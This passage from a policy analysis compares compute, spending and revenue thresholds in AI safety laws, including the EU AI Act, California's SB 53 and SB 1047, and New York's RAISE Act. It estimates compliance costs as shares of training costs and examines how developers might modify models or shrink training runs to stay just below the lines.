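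Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose adjusting the student's compute count instead of adding the teacher's compute to it. They recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer builds on an existing model. With the full allowance, the student in this example would count as 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the EU threshold. Its developer would have spent about $1.3 million on compute, so a $1 million compliance cost would be 77 percent of that.

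Whether the student model is exempt depends on the size of the adjustment, and the evidence for that size is mixed. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. With that figure, the student would count as about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and stay exempt. Their larger figures, such as a model distilled with 50 times less compute than its teacher, compare students with teachers that may well be more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure compute savings.

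### How many modifiers spend this much?

Very few modifiers appear to become providers under the European Commission's one-third test. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the test and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". According to its FAQ, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

Pistillo and Villalobos, drawing on a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, report that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1 percent of pre-training and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For a model that cost $10 million to pre-train, that is less than $100,000, and sometimes less than $1,000. A company spending $100,000 would have to spend 33 times as much to reach the EU trigger.

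Many of those who modify models fall below the compute threshold. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

The 2023 figures probably understate what the most ambitious modifiers spend now, because developers have since moved much more of their training into reinforcement learning. Curl names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as application companies that could get close to the frontier by fine-tuning open models. A well-funded startup can afford $3.3 million of compute, so the number of modifiers above the trigger depends more on whether heavy retraining is worthwhile than on who can afford it. A reasonable guess is that a handful of companies exceed the trigger for models near 10^25 FLOP. At 10^26, where the compute costs $33 million or more, there may be none apart from companies that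 already train their own large models.

### Where should the trigger be?

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower trigger of 15 percent. They wrote about the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold, then added extensive general-purpose training and called it fine-tuning. The 15 percent trigger is meant to count such disguised retraining but not the ordinary fine-tuning that nearly every developer does.

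They get the number from scaling laws, which describe how a model's test error falls as training compute rises:

1. In the data they use, repeated measurements of the error vary by about 1 percent, so an improvement has to be about 2 percent before it is clearly more than noise.
2. The error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15.
3. A 2 percent improvement therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4 percent more.
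4. They round up to 15 percent to avoid false positives.

Under one proposal, regulators would ignore fine-tuning that uses less than 15 percent of the original training compute and count everything above that. They would add up repeated rounds so that a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting the work.

They argue that a 10^26 FLOP run costs around $100 million, so fine-tuning beyond the trigger would cost over $15 million, which only large organizations could afford. The minimum is slightly lower, at about $13 million, because a model trained with 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP needs only 1.3 × 10^25 more to pass 10^26. A $1 million compliance cost would be 7.7 percent of that, which is noticeable but probably bearable.

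The argument doesn't apply to the EU's threshold, where the same calculation gives a minimum of $1.3 million and the share would be 77 percent. The table compares possible triggers at Clark's prices.

| Trigger, as a fraction of original compute | Modifying a 10^25 FLOP model | $1 million as a share | Modifying a 10^26 FLOP model | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 million | 1,000% | $1 million | 100% |
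| 15% | $1.5 million | 67% | $15 million | 6.7% |
| 25% | $2.5 million | 40% | $25 million | 4% |
| One-third | $3.3 million | 30% | $33 million | 3% |

None of these triggers keeps the compliance share small for someone modifying a 10^25 FLOP model. Bringing it down to 5 percent would require a trigger of $20 million of compute, twice what the original model cost.

A higher trigger exempts more capable models. Under the EU rule, a company could add 3 × 10^26 FLOP to a 10^27 FLOP model without becoming its provider, even though that addition is three times California's compute threshold for a frontier model. Modifications that use little compute can also matter. Pistillo and Villalobos show that fine-tuning with less than 10 percent of the original compute produced large gains on particular tasks, including for one model family trained on mathematics. They also cite a method that greatly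 improved performance with 0.1 to 1 percent. Removing a model's safeguards can take even less.

The 15 percent figure is the point where general improvement becomes statistically detectable, which has no particular connection to danger. A fine-tuned model could become much better at designing pathogens while its average test error hardly changed. Lowering the trigger far enough to catch such a model would also catch thousands of harmless ones, whose developers would spend more on compliance than they had on training. A regulator worried about these cases would do better to test for the dangerous ability directly, or to require the original developer to plan for misuse.

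### Costs for open models

SB 1047 took the second approach. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer remained responsible if a modifier stayed below the trigger. The bill's list of derivatives was less clear, since it mentioned fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Developers of covered models had to test whether derivatives could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it.

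The original developer can afford to test whether its model can be turned to harmful purposes. For a 10^26 FLOP model, spending 1 percent of the training compute on this test would cost about $1 million, and the results would be useful to everyone who later modified the model. The cost of being responsible for what strangers do with the model is harder to predict. A company that serves its model online can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the safest response would be not to release the parameters.

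Modifiers would then be worse off, even though they would owe no compliance work themselves. A company that had planned to spend $3.3 million improving an open 10^25 FLOP model would have to spend $10 million training its own, settle for a weaker model or rent access to a closed one. Compliance cost shares don't include this loss. SB 1047 never took effect, so there is no record of how developers would have responded. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't define derivatives as a separate category, and they mainly require disclosure from the original developer.

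In the EU, original developers also have to write documentation for the companies that build on their models, covering intended uses, technical requirements and training data. The original developer can then do this work once for all of those companies. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk. They lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use, forbid it, or require a separate license above a certain number of users.

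A developer can also avoid the EU rules by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If another company obtains the model elsewhere and builds it into a product for the EU market, the Commission considers that company the model's provider. That company may have done no training, in which case its compliance cost as a share of training cost is undefined. If the product cost $500,000 to build, a $1 million compliance bill for a systemic-risk model would be 200 percent of the development cost.

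## Would a revenue or spending test protect smaller developers better?

A revenue test protects more small developers than a spending test does, but it also exempts laboratories that could easily afford to comply. If the heavier duties in California and New York cost a developer $1.5 million a year, a company just above the states' $500 million revenue line would spend 0.3 percent of its sales on compliance. A laboratory with no sales that spends $150 million of investors' money on a training run would be exempt, although compliance would cost it 1 percent of what it spent on the run. A test of $100 million in training spending would apply the duties to that laboratory.

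### How California arrived at $500 million

When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) took up SB 53 in July 2025, the bill had no revenue or spending test. It applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it included a finding that only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" could do so. The committee's amendments added a second condition, yearly revenue above $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Anthropic had used the same figure that month in its proposal for transparency rules.

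The committee justified the change with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report warns against using training compute alone, but it also calls generic tests of company size "generally undesirable". It argues that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models, while a size test could cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. It would accept a test based on revenue or number of employees if the aim is to encourage startups. The committee's choice therefore fits the report's advice if the goal is to limit costs, but not if it is to find dangerous models.

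The $100 million threshold rose to $500 million in less than two months. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) shows the higher figure in the September 2 version of the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The other changes included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

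It is less clear who asked for the higher threshold. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributes the lighter duties below $500 million partly to the technology industry. But in a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet had opposed any focus on developer size and asked for the bill to target risky models, whoever built them. Anthropic supported the final bill, including its exemptions for smaller companies, although Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* lists Anthropic among the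 few companies that remained above the threshold.

The September amendments also added some duties for developers below the revenue line, who would have had none under the July version. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP has to publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents under the final version. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the committee that he didn't want to place "the same obligations on startups" as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. When a colleague asked about bad actors with less than $500 million in revenue, Wiener replied that the bill had to strike a balance.

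### Why New York gave up its spending test

New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with a test based on training costs. Cooley explains that the test covered developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute and had at least one frontier model that cost over $5 million. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text that closely matched SB 53. The new text included SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

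Hochul's stated reasons were consistency and clarity. She wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and in the signing memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected to duties that were too vague. Neither reason explains why revenue is a better measure than spending.

The industry pressed for California's text. Dayen reports in The American Prospect that the trade association Tech:NYC wanted the RAISE Act to look more like SB 53, and that the association and the venture capitalist Ron Conway had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in New York.

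Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, also raised money for Hochul, holding a fundraiser that brought in $250,000, according to Lapowsky, a journalist who covered the negotiations for the news site Transformer. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on the decision. Lapowsky's sources said that the governor's draft went further than Tech:NYC had sought, and that the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's original wording. So the evidence that industry wanted a copy of SB 53 is fairly good, but there is little sign that anyone lobbied for the revenue test in particular.

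The bill's sponsors tried to keep the spending test but failed. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gives two arguments for the test. Many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars from investors while earning little or nothing, and companies in countries such as China generally have lower revenue. The second argument is weaker for companies in large groups, because both states count affiliates' revenue. For example, low sales of their own models don't exempt Alibaba's AI developers, but they might exempt an independent Chinese laboratory.

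### Three tests applied to three developers

The illustrative figures below show how each test would affect the same three companies. They assume that 10^26 FLOP of training costs about $82 million, based on 8-bit training at March 2026 rental prices, and that the full duties cost $1.5 million a year.

| | Large company | Well-funded laboratory | Open-model company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | None | $200 million |
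| Cost of largest training run | $1 billion | $150 million | $20 million |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.5 million as a share of the run | 0.15% | 1% | 7.5% |
| $1.5 million as a share of revenue | 0.01% | No revenue | 0.75% |

The laboratory stands for companies like Safe Superintelligence, which Transformer cites as an example of a developer thought to do large training runs without any revenue. The next table shows which of the three would owe the full duties under each test.

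| Test | Large company | Laboratory | Open-model company | Highest share of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7.5% |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | 1% |
| Training spending above $100 million | Yes | Yes | No | 1% |
| Revenue above $100 million, with no compute test | Yes | No | Yes | 7.5% |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | 0.15% |

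A $100 million revenue test alone would keep the cost share no lower than the 10^25 FLOP threshold does. It would cover the open-model company, whose compliance cost is the largest share of its training cost, and exempt the laboratory, which could afford the work. SB 53 avoids this by covering only developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold. The compute threshold also reduces much of the concern about large companies in other industries, since few of them train models with 10^26 FLOP.

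Only the spending test directly limits compliance cost as a share of training cost, in this example to 1.5 percent. The revenue test instead limits compliance cost to 0.3 percent of revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trained a single 10^26 FLOP model for $82 million would pay 1.8 percent of its training cost for compliance, but it could easily afford this because it would be only 0.015 percent of its revenue.

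Revenue is a very poor measure of a laboratory's ability to pay for compliance. A company that has raised enough to spend $150 million on one training run can find another $1.5 million. Mowshowitz made this argument about SB 1047 in 2024, dismissing the idea that a company spending more than $100 million on compute could be a "little guy" that ordinary regulation would crush. I think he is right about money, but the argument is less convincing about staff. A laboratory with a few dozen employees would notice losing five of them to compliance work, even if it could easily pay their salaries.

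Current state laws would require very little of the laboratory. A short report would cost $4,000 by the earlier estimate, or 0.003 percent of the cost of its training run. The laboratory would owe that report only when it made the model available to others, which a laboratory that sells nothing may never do. It also wouldn't have to send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, because only developers above the revenue line must do so. Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release.

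Andreessen Horowitz still objected that SB 53 might drive startups out of the market. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, credited the law with "thoughtful provisions" for startups but argued that regulating how companies develop AI would entrench the biggest companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. A $4,000 report seems unlikely to do that. The objection makes more sense for a company approaching $500 million in revenue, or as a prediction that legislators will add duties later.

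The tests also differ in how easily a developer or regulator can apply them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest checking when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it:

- **Compute:** A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the cloud company that supplies the chips may be able to check it.
- **Spending:** The same run costs different companies different amounts, so a fair test needs an agreed market price. In 16-bit arithmetic, the laboratory's $150 million would buy only about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A pure spending test would still cover it, but SB 1047 would not have, because that bill also required 10^26 FLOP.
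- **Revenue:** Companies already keep accounts, and the state laws use the previous calendar year, so a developer knows in January whether it owes the full duties. Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue but usually not a private laboratory's.

### Should the law regulate companies instead of models?

SB 53 already moves partway toward regulating companies rather than individual models, since its main duties fall on large developers and cover how they manage risk in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) defend this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They propose basing duties on characteristics of the company developing the most powerful AI, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, instead of the compute used for any one model.

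Supporters of company-level rules argue that many of the risks come from how a company operates. Weak security, careless internal use and poor oversight can affect every model a company has, including those it never releases. Supporters also argue that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, as developers get more from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before answering. A company-level rule also removes the need to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

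A threshold based on yearly research spending would also limit the cost share. If the threshold were $1 billion, for example, a $1.5 million bill could never exceed 0.15 percent of a covered developer's research spending. If total research computing costs 4 to 10 times as much as final runs, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the laboratory with a $150 million run would spend $600 million to $1.5 billion and could fall on either side of the threshold. The open-model company would spend at most $200 million, so it would owe nothing.

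The main objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 cited DeepSeek as an example, following Bommasani and colleagues. A company-level rule would miss such a developer until its spending reached the rule's threshold, whereas a compute threshold might catch its first large run. This objection is about safety rather than cost, and it applies to every test that exempts developers for being small. A legislature could address it by keeping a light duty for anyone above a compute threshold, as California does, or by letting a regulator add a particular company. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would instead have let the state's attorney general revise the definition of a large developer, but would have required new legislation to cover less well-resourced ones.

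The federal government has gone further by naming the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), is a set of voluntary commitments with no compute threshold. Companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

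For companies of that size, the cost share is negligible. A $300,000 audit would be 0.03 percent of the cost of a $1 billion run. Neither the laboratory nor the open-model company in the tables would owe anything unless it signed. Developers also have no reason to shrink a training run under a list of signatories. But the list goes out of date when a new developer reaches the frontier, and a company can avoid the commitments by declining to sign.

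### What happens just above the line?

Any fixed test creates a sudden jump in cost. A company with $499 million in revenue owes a short report that might cost $4,000, while one with $501 million must meet the full duties, which cost $1.5 million. The extra $2 million in revenue would cover that cost only if the company kept at least 75 percent of it as profit.

But few companies would have a reason to hold back their sales. At a 20 percent profit margin, a company recovers the $1.5 million once its revenue is $7.5 million above the $500 million threshold. Only a company that expected to finish the year between $500 million and $507.5 million would save money by selling less. A growing AI developer could easily go from $400 million one year to $800 million the next and skip that range. Splitting the business in two wouldn't keep it under the threshold either, because the law adds affiliates'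 revenue together.

Staying just below a compute line is much easier. Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue plans its first run above 10^26 FLOP, at 1.05 × 10^26. Cutting the run to 0.99 × 10^26 would reduce compute by about 6 percent. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, this would raise the model's test error by about 0.9 percent, which is within the normal variation between measurements. The company would save the $1.5 million and about $5 million in chip rental. A company that needed 10^27 FLOP to compete could not do this, because cutting its compute by 90 percent would raise the error by about 41 percent.

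The incentive to stay just below a threshold is largest at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A training run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $8.7 million in 8-bit arithmetic, and The Future Society estimates compliance costs at $1.06 million, so avoiding them would save the equivalent of 12 percent of the training cost. But later training by the same developer also counts toward the European total, so a company that stopped at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP could add only 10^23 FLOP of updates before reaching the threshold.

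### Do companies stay small to avoid regulation?

In other fields, some companies stay below a size threshold to avoid the rules that apply above it. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French companies from 1995 to 2007. Many French labor laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees, and they found an unusually large number of companies just below that size. They estimated that the laws cost companies about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP when wages could not fall freely to offset the cost, and at 0.9 percent when they could.

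The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer comparison because it required an expensive review of a company's internal controls. Companies could put off the review as long as outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* that some companies seemed to stay small on purpose. These companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and released more bad news.

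The companies in both cases could stay the same size for years without much harm. A frontier developer that stops growing soon falls behind its competitors, so I expect less of this behavior around the $500 million revenue line. The compute lines seem more exposed to it, since a developer can use less compute for one training run without shrinking the company.

No published study appears to show that an AI developer has kept a model below a threshold to avoid a law. This is only weak evidence that none has, because such behavior would be hard to detect. When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are far too rough to distinguish a model trained with 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 1.05 × 10^25. A regulator with access to developers' records could look for an unusual number of runs just below the threshold.

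### Phasing in the duties

Legislators can make the jump in compliance cost smaller by adding duties in steps. A law could require $500,000 of compliance work at $500 million in revenue, another $500,000 at $1 billion and another $500,000 at $2 billion, instead of all $1.5 million at $500 million. The largest jump would then be 0.1 percent of revenue instead of 0.3 percent. Developers would have a reason to stay below each threshold, but a weaker one than under a single threshold.

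The order of the duties also matters. Incident reporting suits the lowest step because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company pays to report only when something has gone wrong. A short description of each model is also cheap. Outside audits and a permanent risk team belong at higher steps because they cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. California's two tiers already roughly follow this order.

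A law can also phase in duties over time. The revenue test has a short delay built in, because a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer in 2028. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have delayed yearly audits until 2030 so that enough qualified auditors could enter the market. That delay could lower the price of an audit, but it would not give extra time to a company that crossed the line in 2031. A grace period that starts when each company crosses would help more. With a year to build its framework, a first-time developer could spread out its hiring and would be less likely to delay a release while it wrote the documents.

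Phasing in duties by revenue would still exempt the laboratory with no sales, however many steps the law has. The simplest fix would be to apply the full duties to any developer above 10^26 FLOP with either $500 million in revenue or $100 million in yearly training spending. In the example above, this would cover the laboratory, at a compliance cost of 1 percent of the cost of its run, and still exempt the open-model company. Regulators would have to measure both revenue and spending, and a startup just above $100 million in spending would pay up to 1.5 percent. A grace period could reduce that cost in its first year.
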